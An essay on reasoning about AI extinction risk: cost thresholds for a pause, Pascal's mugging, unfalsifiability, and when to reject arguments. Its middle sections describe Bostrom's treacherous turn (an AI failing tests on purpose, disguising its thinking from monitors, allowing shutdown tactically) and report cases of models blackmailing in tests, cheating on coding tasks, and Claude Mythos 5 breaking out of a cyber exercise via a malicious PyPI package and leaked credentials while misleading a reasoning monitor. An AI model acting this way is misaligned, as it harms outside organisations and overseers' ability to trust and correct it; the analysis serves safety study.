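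The rule does not apply to people who object to a measure regardless of its average result. Most people would not allow a government to imprison someone who is 60% likely to commit a crime, even if doing so would do more good than harm on average. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write that a liberal state should not justify limits on freedom with beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

For those who accept the rule, the result depends heavily on what C includes. The table shows thresholds for a hypothetical five-year pause in AI development, with everything measured in lives and L set at 8 billion. The last column assumes that the pause removes only a tenth of the danger, which makes the threshold ten times higher.

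| What the pause costs | C | Threshold if it removes all the danger | Threshold if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest loss of income | 80,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Treatments that would save 1.6 million people a year | 8 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Treatments that would save 16 million people a year | 80 million | 1% | 10% |

If a pause removed all the danger of extinction but caused 8 million deaths, about 0.1% of the world's population, the median expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament should both support it, because they put the risk at 3% and 0.38%. If it caused 80 million deaths, about 1%, only the expert should. If it also removed only a tenth of the danger, neither should. The harm from a pause looks small to a pessimist who counts only lost income and enormous to an optimist who assumes AI would bring miraculous medicines. Those medicines and the effect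 of a pause are no easier to forecast than extinction.

The benefits lost to a pause can also include safety. If AI developed during those five years would have prevented a 0.5% chance of extinction from an engineered disease, the pause would lead to another 40 million deaths on average. Cowen's remark that AI may help with other existential risks therefore belongs in the calculation, but both that help and the danger from AI need numerical estimates.

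### Pascal's mugging

If L is large enough, the rule justifies almost any precaution. If L includes 10 quadrillion possible future people, a pause that causes 80 million deaths would be worthwhile if it removed a 1 in 125 million chance of extinction, which nobody can tell from zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the reward is infinite. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger uses the same reasoning to get a wallet from a victim who doesn't believe the stranger's threat.

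But anyone can make up such a threat. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked whether physicists should stop using the Large Hadron Collider in case it destroys the universe, and whether people were wrong to invent radio because hostile aliens might hear it. Another jokingly imagined a fleet of alien warships on its way to demolish the Earth, which only rapid progress in AI could stop, and asked, "Are you willing to take that chance?" If tiny probabilities count, they can support speeding up AI as easily as slowing it down.

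The objection works only when the probability is tiny and the argument relies entirely on the size of the loss. Irving's 50% and Hubinger's 10% may be wrong, but they are not tiny, so a critic has to dispute the reasons behind them. The objection does apply to a pessimist who cannot defend 10% and then says that one in a billion would be enough.

*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, by the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), is a case in between. Gowers is very unsure how great the risk is, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they would save over eight million lives on average. He counts only people alive today, so his argument doesn't depend on an astronomical L. Its weak point is the 0.1%, which is as hard to know as the effect of any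 other safety project.

### Does the same standard apply to both sides?

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. The principle is sound. If a claim starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to reach even odds. But people have to agree that a claim is extraordinary before they can use the principle against it, and here they disagree about that. The book's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is very strong, since one plausible way to survive is enough to cast doubt on it. A claim that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe needs much less support.

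The reviewer also makes strong claims, such as that markets, societies and ecosystems "will constrain the AI". This is a prediction about a kind of system nobody has seen, and it is supported mostly by analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same problem with their remedy, which is to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and to destroy illegal data centres, by air strikes if necessary. They say this would make little difference to most people's lives. If AI developers must prove that their systems are safe, anyone who proposes a worldwide ban enforced by bombing should have to show that the ban is safe.

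Alexander calls it an isolated demand for rigour when someone asks an opponent for a level of proof that they ask of no one else. The charge only partly fits Cowen, since he also expects models from people who worry about epidemics and the climate. But he gave no model of the good when he wrote that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks for a different kind of precision. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, and complains that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard. This request is reasonable. Pessimists can meet it by saying which systems would do what, and optimists who promise that "AI" will cure cancer should do the same.

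Different standards of proof can be fair if people can defend the difference. Many countries require a drug company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but do not require a publisher to show that a book is harmless. Someone who thinks AI is more like a medicine will put the burden of proof on the developer, and someone who thinks AI is more like a book will put that burden on the regulator. They can then discuss how far a mistake could spread and whether anyone could undo it, which is more useful than each demanding proof from the other.

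### What to believe and what to do

A person who thinks there is probably no fire can still sensibly leave a building when the alarm sounds, because leaving is easy and staying might be fatal. Arguments about AI often confuse what to believe about a risk with what to do about it. According to the summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen thinks worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is "far from certain". The first complaint is about what to believe, and the second is about what to do. A risk that is far from certain can still justify some loss of freedom, depending on how much freedom is lost.

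When the question is what to believe, anyone who states a probability, high or low, should be able to give reasons for it, but they don't have to convince the most stubborn critic. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes this point about radical sceptics, who doubt even that the past is a guide to the future. Nobody can force such sceptics to give up their doubt, so people should ask whether the sceptics' arguments give them reason to change their own minds, and otherwise use their best judgement.

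People with very different estimates of the risk can sometimes agree on what to do. Cowen has funded work on alignment, although he calls extinction a distant possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader who questioned their forecast also asked whether such policies should be worthwhile if the risk is high. A cheap measure, such as requiring companies to report accidents, could easily be worthwhile in both cases. But someone who puts the risk at 30% will not think it is enough, and the two sides still have to argue about the odds when they consider expensive measures.

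## When does explaining away evidence make a claim untestable?

New evidence can bring people's estimates of the risk closer together only if both sides accept it as evidence. When an observation seems to count against a claim, people who believe the claim can often explain why it doesn't. They may be right. Someone with HIV can feel healthy for years, so feeling healthy is weak evidence that a person is uninfected. But if believers can explain away every possible observation, critics call the claim unfalsifiable.

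### Testing an AI for benevolence

One such dispute is over the proposal to test AI systems before releasing them. John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) examines Nick Bostrom's answer to that proposal. Danaher, a law lecturer, sympathises with the pessimists and says he wants to "debug" their argument.

The critics he has in mind would keep a new AI in a "box", a closed environment that simulates real situations. They would test it there many times and release it only if it always behaved well. They reason inductively that an AI that has seemed benevolent in many realistic tests probably is benevolent.

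Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is too strong to stop. An AI whose goals conflict with people's could work out that good behaviour will get it released. A benevolent AI would also behave well while confined, so testers cannot tell from good behaviour which kind of AI they have.

Bostrom describes several forms the deception could take. The AI might fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. If programmers monitored its internal workings, it might adjust its thinking to look harmless. It might even let them shut it down, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. People might be able to catch an AI at the moment it first realised it should deceive them, but Bostrom thinks it could quickly hide that realisation too.

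Danaher asks whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom, and finds no clear answer in Bostrom's book. Danaher suspects that no amount would, partly because Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against several safety proposals and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly.

### The deer in the forest fire

Danaher noticed that some religious philosophers argue in the same way. Critics of religion say that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire that nobody sees. He argued that because the suffering seems to serve no purpose, it probably serves none, and so such a God probably doesn't exist.

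Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems to serve no purpose" to "probably serves none". They say people know only a few of the possible goods and have no reason to think these are typical of the rest, so God might have a reason that no human could grasp.

In both disputes the critics reason from how something looks to how it is. The believers answer that a being far more intelligent than people may have purposes that people can't see. But the sceptical theist explains away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent goodness.

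Sceptical theism may undermine ordinary moral judgement. Suppose a sceptical theist walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If terrible suffering may serve a good beyond human understanding, the theist has no way to know whether rescuing the child would do more good than harm. Critics use this case to argue that people who doubt their judgement about the deer's suffering cannot then rely on it when they meet the child. Danaher takes no side on whether sceptical theists can escape this problem, but he asks whether Bostrom has a similar one.

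### Two opposite conclusions

If an AI can hide its abilities, an AI that seems limited may already be dangerous. Danaher suggested in 2015 that nobody could tell from the behaviour of Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, whether they were hiding abilities until they had a chance to use them.

He draws two opposite conclusions from this. The first is that the idea of the treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs, so people should abandon or revise it. Engineers have always relied on how their machines behaved in the past, and this has mostly worked. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but everyone sensibly still expects it to. On this view, AI may still be dangerous, but careful testing is a good way to find out whether it is.

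The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right but should be more worried. If people cannot judge an AI by its behaviour, they should stop all AI research now and hope that no existing system has already deceived them. The benefits of AI would not justify continuing, because they might be part of an AI's long plan to gain people's trust. Danaher does not choose between these conclusions. He thinks the two sides first need to agree on how likely a possible scenario must be before anyone should act on it.

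Both conclusions depend on the treacherous turn making every AI's behaviour equally uninformative, but deceiving testers takes particular abilities, such as working out what they want to see. Watson's engineers built it to find answers to quiz questions and had no reason to think it had such abilities. So a pessimist can trust Watson and still distrust a system that has shown them. AI researchers, unlike theologians, can also run the same AI thousands of times, change one detail of its situation, and look at what happens inside it. Bostrom's worry that an AI would defeat such monitoring applies only to an AI capable of it, and researchers can look for early forms of that capability in weaker systems.

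### How much good behaviour should count

A numerical example shows what lies between Danaher's two conclusions. Suppose someone thinks a new AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned. An aligned AI would behave well in a certain test 99% of the time. A misaligned one would behave well 90% of the time, either because it was pretending or because the test gave it no reason to behave badly.

| Result | Aligned and gives this result | Misaligned and gives this result | Chance of this result | Estimate of misalignment afterwards |
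|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 | 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.180 | 0.972 | 0.180 / 0.972 = 0.185 |
| Bad behaviour | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.020 / 0.028 = 0.714 |

Good behaviour lowers the estimated probability that the AI is misaligned only slightly, from 20% to about 18.5%, while bad behaviour raises it to about 71%. These unequal changes follow from the numbers, though they can look like prejudice. Aligned and misaligned AIs both behave well nearly all the time, so good behaviour does little to distinguish them, but bad behaviour is ten times as likely from a misaligned AI.

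The average of the two new estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the original 20%:

0.972 × 0.185 + 0.028 × 0.714 = 0.2

Whatever estimate someone starts with, if one possible result would raise it, another must lower it. So a pessimist can say that good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, but can call it no evidence at all only if bad behaviour would also be no evidence of danger. Someone who says that bad behaviour shows an AI is dangerous, and that good behaviour shows it is cunning, expects to become more worried whatever the test shows, and so should have been more worried before it.

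The rule also applies to optimists. Someone who dismisses an AI's misbehaviour in a laboratory because the situation was artificial cannot cite good behaviour in the same situation as evidence of safety.

Good behaviour can occasionally be suspicious. If aligned models usually make a few mistakes in a test, a perfect record might suggest that a model had recognised the test and was being careful. For that suspicion to be testable, a few ordinary mistakes would have to count as evidence against it.

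The treacherous turn matters most when testers repeat the test. If the results were independent of each other, fifty good results in a row would reduce the estimated probability that the AI is misaligned from 20% to about 0.2%. But if a quarter of misaligned AIs are careful deceivers, which behave exactly like aligned ones until they are strong enough to win, testing will gradually rule out only the clumsy ones. The estimate would fall towards 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%, but never below it. To lower it further, researchers would need another kind of evidence, just as a doctor needs a blood test to find out whether a healthy-looking patient has HIV.

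### Built-in protection

Philosophers have studied how beliefs in other fields are protected from evidence. Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman (2011), in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, distinguish two ways this happens. An immunising strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside a belief system to deflect criticism. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the belief system itself. For example, conspiracy theories often imply that the conspirators will have destroyed the evidence.

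The treacherous turn belongs to the second kind. If an AI has goals that people would oppose, and is clever enough to know it, it has a reason to hide them. The idea therefore follows from the pessimists' theory and did not have to be added to explain a failed prediction. Bostrom published it before anyone had an AI capable enough to test it on.

A theory can imply that evidence will be hard to find and still be true. If a company suspects that one of its employees is a spy, it should expect the spy to look loyal. But it can look for other evidence, for example by giving each suspect a different false document and seeing which one reaches a competitor. If it tries several such methods and finds nothing, it should become less suspicious. Its belief is unfalsifiable only if it counts each failure to find the spy as further proof of the spy's skill.

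### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Ten years after Danaher's paper, three founders of the AI company Mechanize accused Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known AI pessimists, of holding such a belief. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to the pair's book, which compares AI training to evolution. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but it left them with a taste for ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce AIs with equally unpredictable aims, and they expect those AIs to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

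Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about today's AI, so that people can check it in time. They don't need to see a murderous superintelligence before they believe the book. They think the evidence so far goes against it, because millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training did not include, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

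Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Developers repeatedly trained these models to sound friendly, so a model's statement that it is friendly is not much evidence about its aims. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say something similar about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence nobody should take the second possibility seriously.

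The comparison leaves out why people trust the colleague. They know from long experience that people who bring cookies to work hardly ever poison them, but nobody has similar experience with AIs strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that a trained model would make friendly statements whatever its aims were. But what a model does with real tools in an unfamiliar situation is better evidence than what it says about itself, and Barnett and colleagues can fairly ask how much good conduct of that kind it would take to change the pessimists' minds.

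Yudkowsky has answered the charge by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner cannot predict the moves of a leading chess program but can predict that it will win. Similarly, nobody knows when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour.

These examples show that a prediction can be useful even when the path to the outcome is vague. But people trust these predictions because chess programs have beaten many beginners and physicists have measured many atoms. A good theory of how something will end also usually predicts something along the way. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes should find it next month. The chess comparison assumes that people and AI will be opponents in a game that only one side can win, which is part of what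 the pessimist has to show.

Another answer is that some real dangers give little warning. HIV is an example, but doctors know this only because they have seen the later stages of the disease, and nobody has observed a superintelligent AI. The lack of early signs makes the pessimist's claim hard to check, but not false. The opposite claim, that no AI will ever try to take over, is just as hard to confirm, because it would seem correct until an AI tried.

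The lack of early signs cannot justify great confidence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Getting from even odds to 99.5% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. Kraus thinks the book does not establish how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or how people would respond before anyone built one. He adds that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

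Some readers rejected the demand for evidence altogether. One argued, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. On this view, replying that "there's no empirical evidence" does not rebut these arguments. But the premise that training gives AIs unpredictable aims is a claim about the world, so people can reasonably ask for evidence of it.

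Barnett and colleagues also challenge that premise. They write that evolution could change only people's genes, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network, which is more like how a brain learns. Another forum reader answered that developers make all those adjustments with a rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, and so have much less control than the essay suggests. Researchers can investigate this in current systems by checking how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers trained it to do.

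### Is blackmail human or alien?

The pessimists did offer some evidence. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of misbehaviour:

- Claude Opus 4 schemed and blackmailed people in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a person to save themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
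- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusions and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the items on the list are what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of them are "distinctly human", pointing out that Hitler was a real person. They conclude that every item is better evidence for human drives than for alien ones.

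This reply has the same fault that Barnett and colleagues find in the book. AI models learn from human writing, so almost any harm they do will resemble something a person has done. If the list had included theft, torture or founding a cult, Barnett and colleagues could have called those human too. They do discuss the alien-looking behaviour that models show when given strange inputs designed to confuse them, but they set it aside, arguing that future AIs may not face such inputs. They therefore count human-looking misbehaviour as support for their theory without counting alien-looking misbehaviour against it. They could repair the argument by describing what alien behaviour would look like in ordinary use and how much of it would change their minds.

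They have a better reply in the same passage, which is that these behaviours are rare. Anyone can check that by counting.

The theory of alien drives is also too flexible. It didn't predict that chatbots would flatter people or praise Hitler, and it would have fitted a different list of behaviours equally well. A behaviour favours one theory over the other only if it is more likely when that theory is true. Cheating on coding tasks would surprise neither side. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles. Someone on the forum cited this to show that researchers knew about the problem before Yudkowsky's institute existed. Cheating is good evidence that rewards can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but people who expect AI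 to go well can accept that too.

A different commenter called the word "alien" a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That is sensible, and a chatbot's praise of Hitler is worrying even though humans have praised him too. But the commenter has replaced the book's argument with a different one. Barnett and colleagues were answering the claim that AIs will have aims utterly unlike ours, and a pessimist who no longer relies on that claim should say so.

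### Testing an excuse

Researchers can now study parts of the treacherous turn separately, by asking whether a model recognises tests, whether it behaves differently when it does, and whether the reasons it gives are the ones that drive its behaviour. Evidence that some models recognise tests has made the possibility that a model is pretending more serious than it was when Danaher wrote about Watson. But a model can recognise a test without having a hidden plan.

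In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

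In July, Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying that the models appeared to think these systems were part of a simulation. This made the incidents less alarming, because it meant the attacks were misunderstandings. But the explanation relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic reported several tests of the explanation and concluded that its original claim was too strong.

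Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It usually treated signs of the real internet as signs of a very good simulation, which in effect protected its claim that it was in a simulation from the evidence against it. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

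The researchers then replayed the incident with altered evidence, starting just before the model committed to uploading the package. When the signs of a real network were stronger, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it carried on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. If the main cause had been a mistaken belief that the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour. The model gave up its original route only when it received an explicit message that it had reached a live computer on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of those replays.

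These results are evidence that the model is reckless, but they do not show a treacherous turn. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the actions and no goal beyond finishing the exercise. A pessimist who would have treated concealment as strong evidence of a treacherous turn should treat its absence as at least weak evidence against one.

Other results give the pessimist some support. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it the answers were private, compared with 13% otherwise. A monitoring system that read the model's reasoning missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A model's explanations of its own conduct can therefore mislead its overseers, whether or not it intends them to.

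An optimist can reply that newer models do better. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about using the result to judge how they would behave in the real world.

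A wrongly configured connection cannot explain a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, because testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

### Can a claim of safety fail?

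Companies' claims that their models are safe can be untestable too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is widespread but undiscovered, based partly on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the present ones. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which is the weakness a treacherous turn would exploit.

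METR assigned three of its researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), to review this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods would give a reassuring answer whether the risk was high or low, that answer is not evidence that the risk is low.

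The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies generally do not make claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

A company could make its claim easier to check by measuring how often its methods fail. Outside researchers could secretly train some models to pursue a harmful aim and hide it, and the company could say in advance how many of them it expected to catch. If the company never raised a false alarm and caught 90% of these models, a clean result on a new model would lower a 20% estimate of misalignment to about 2.4%. If it caught only 10%, a clean result would lower the estimate to just 18.4%. A pessimist could object that planted aims may be easier to find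 than aims that arise by accident. That objection is reasonable if the pessimist can say what makes planted aims easier to find, because the researchers could then plant aims without that feature and repeat the experiment.

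## May one reject an argument without finding its flaw?

Some people read the pessimists' case, can't say which step is wrong, and still don't believe it. Pessimists find this exasperating, but everyone treats some arguments this way. Here is one:

1. Let *a* and *b* be the same number, and not zero. Then *a*² = *ab*.
2. Subtract *b*² from both sides: *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*².
3. Factorise: (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).
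4. Divide both sides by (*a* − *b*): *a* + *b* = *b*.
5. Since *a* = *b*, this means that 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1, and therefore 1 = 0.

Someone who has forgotten most of their algebra may accept every line, but shouldn't begin to doubt that 1 and 0 are different. (The mistake is in step 4. Because *a* equals *b*, *a* − *b* is zero, and nobody can divide by zero.)

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that people can treat some controversial arguments in the same way. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" for someone who has spent a reasonable time on it, finds each step compelling and can't point to a mistake. That person may still know that its conclusion is false. For example, a murderer learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He has no idea how they got there, but he remembers committing the crime, so he knows that the argument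 for his innocence is misleading.

Clever people work hard on both sides of any controversial question, often with methods that outsiders can't check. So anyone who knows something controversial should expect that somebody could produce an argument against it that they couldn't find a flaw in. Meeting such an argument is therefore unsurprising, and Fantl thinks it often gives them little reason to change their minds. He quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who points out that the best explanation for failing to find a flaw may be one's own limitations.

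The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that knowing something does not justify ignoring all evidence against it, because new evidence can destroy the knowledge. If someone knows that Tom stole a book, any evidence that he didn't must be misleading, but learning of that evidence could still make them stop knowing that he did. Fantl agrees, but thinks this is much less likely when the evidence is unsurprising. He also accepts that a person who barely knows something may stop knowing it after hearing even a weak counterargument.

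### When ignorance helps

Fantl uses probability to show when an argument's apparent flawlessness matters. Suppose an amateur and an expert both think a claim has a 5% chance of being true, then hear an argument for it that looks flawless to them.

| Listener | Looks flawless if the claim is true | Looks flawless if the claim is false | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 90% | 60% | 7% |
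| Expert | 90% | 5% | 49% |

The amateur's new estimate is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.073

Misleading arguments on this subject often fool amateurs but seldom fool experts. An amateur who finds an argument convincing therefore has weak evidence that its conclusion is true, while an expert should take the same argument much more seriously. Fantl concludes that a lack of expertise can sometimes help people keep knowledge that an expert would lose.

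He adds that finding a flaw can be weak evidence too. People tend to find faults in arguments they dislike, including good ones. An optimist who quickly finds a flaw in the pessimist's case may therefore have learned less than they think.

Fantl argues that people who are easily fooled can still have reason to trust the arguments for their own beliefs, because they may be better at judging the evidence behind those beliefs than the evidence in the counterargument. This is true of the murderer, who can rely on memory. Fantl's reply is harder to apply to AI. Someone confident that superintelligence won't kill everyone has never observed a superintelligence and relies on general expectations about technology, which are not obviously easier to judge than the pessimist's claims about goals and power.

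Even when the answer applies, it may not settle what to do. The amateur in the table still gives the claim a 7% chance, which would be easy to ignore if the claim were about the fall of Troy but alarming if it were about human extinction.

The method protects false beliefs as well as true ones. In early 2025, a sceptic who felt sure that AI couldn't do research-level mathematics might have dismissed any argument that it soon would, as clever reasoning in an unfamiliar field, and would have been wrong within two years. A pessimist who is certain of catastrophe can dismiss any new safety proposal in the same way. Fantl's argument covers only people who know that a conclusion is false, but people who merely feel sure of it may think they know.

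Fantl discusses the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's case of someone who studied an economic question carefully fifteen years ago and formed a view. An internet search now turns up hundreds of articles and books on the question, some of which challenge that view. Ballantyne thinks it is usually no longer rational to hold the old view, even though the old reasons still seem good. Fantl is more optimistic, and points out that people know the Holocaust happened without having read the books that deny it. Most beliefs about AI are closer to Ballantyne's case, because the evidence changes so quickly.

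### Convinced by every book

Scott Alexander adopted a similar policy after reading a lot of bad history. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in January 2013, describes how Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* completely convinced him. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so good that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this continued for several more rounds.

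Alexander escaped by reading similar authors. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and a third to giant waves from a meteor strike. No two of these theories could both be true, yet each had seemed practically proven. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he now accepts what archaeology professors say, whatever he hears from anyone else. If false arguments convince him as much as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his original opinion.

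Alexander uses this policy only for notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, though he thinks most people should use it more widely. He acknowledges that people who reject every conclusion that sounds weird will keep the beliefs of those around them, which in some circles include astrology. He thinks people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or believe Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

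A law student who commented on the essay gave an example of a refusal that turned out well. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law. The student wrote that the legal and scientific arguments for the law were very convincing at the time. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons, so nobody else could consider them. The student thought Butler might just have been lucky.

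Alexander's policy works well for ancient history because he had tested his own judgement and found that it failed, and because the professors largely agree. Someone who finds pessimists and optimists convincing in turn has also learned to distrust their own judgement. But experts on AI disagree widely, and even their median estimate of the danger in the 2022 forecasting tournament was far from negligible, so deferring to them doesn't justify dismissing it. Alexander takes the danger seriously, so he evidently doesn't think the policy requires him to ignore arguments about AI.

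### The visitors in robes

Maciej Cegłowski does think it applies to AI. In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk at a web conference in Zagreb, he described himself as incredibly easy to persuade. He used to listen to a radio programme about fringe theories while driving home at night, and would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. The case for superintelligence gives him the same feeling.

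Maciej Cegłowski imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour of argument, he can't refute them. He would still conclude that they belong to a cult, because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

Cegłowski first objects to the case itself, that AI is dangerous. One objection is that Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than a cat but could not have talked one into a cat carrier. He then gives "outside arguments" for people who find the case persuasive anyway. Several of these are about how the belief affects people. He says it leads young programmers to think the fate of the universe depends on them and gives rich ones an excuse to seek power. But AI could be dangerous even if believing so had these effects.

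Another outside argument is that the belief resembles a religion, with a godlike being, a promise of immortality and an urgent need for money. This is a reason to suspect wishful thinking, and it applies at least as much to optimists who expect AI to abolish death. But resemblance doesn't reliably separate bad arguments from good ones. Fantl considers rejecting arguments because people have already shown similar ones to be flawed, and he would like to use this rule against arguments for racist conclusions. He worries that it would also count against views he accepts, since opponents of abortion say that its defenders reason as slaveholders did.

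Cegłowski's best outside argument compares AI risk to string theory, a branch of physics that is very hard to test. People can reason for many steps without an experiment to correct them and become sure of a preposterous conclusion. This is a good reason to distrust a long argument, whoever makes it. The comparison has less force now than in 2016, because researchers can test some of the steps, such as whether models recognise evaluations.

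The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, replied to each of Cegłowski's points in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The reply imagines two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Objecting that the speaker is a clown works equally well against both, while showing that the claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the second. MIRI distrusts outside arguments, such as the objection about clowns, because people can use them just as easily against unusual beliefs that are true. Such arguments would have led someone to bet against the Wright brothers.

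Appearances carry some information if groups that live in compounds and speak in unison are wrong more often than other groups. MIRI accepts this, but holds that appearances matter much less once someone has heard the arguments. That is right for a listener who can judge the arguments, but Cegłowski argues that the listener can't. So they disagree partly about how well listeners can judge, and that ability varies from one step of the argument to the next. A web developer may have no idea whether a superintelligence would share human values, but can judge whether a program could rent a server and copy itself there. Someone who distrusts their judgement about the whole case can still examine the steps they understand.

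### "They have not engaged with the arguments"

Pessimists sometimes answer sceptics by saying that people who study their case properly end up believing it. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's explanation of how this could happen even if the case were wrong.

Suppose people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How convincing each person finds the arguments depends on their real strength plus some random error. Those who find the arguments too weak leave. The others state their remaining objections and hear a second round of arguments in reply, and the process repeats.

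If 1,000 people start and half of those remaining leave at each of five rounds, about 31 are left at the end, all of whom believe the claim. They will also think that each of the roughly 969 critics left for a bad reason, because they all accepted the step that the critic rejected. But if all 1,000 had stayed for all five rounds and reacted to each step in the same way, about 969 would still have rejected at least one.

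Now suppose that the claim is false, its arguments are weaker, and 60% leave at each round. About 10 people remain instead of 31, and they are just as unanimous. Agreement among those who remain is therefore no evidence for the claim. The share who left is some evidence, but few movements track it.

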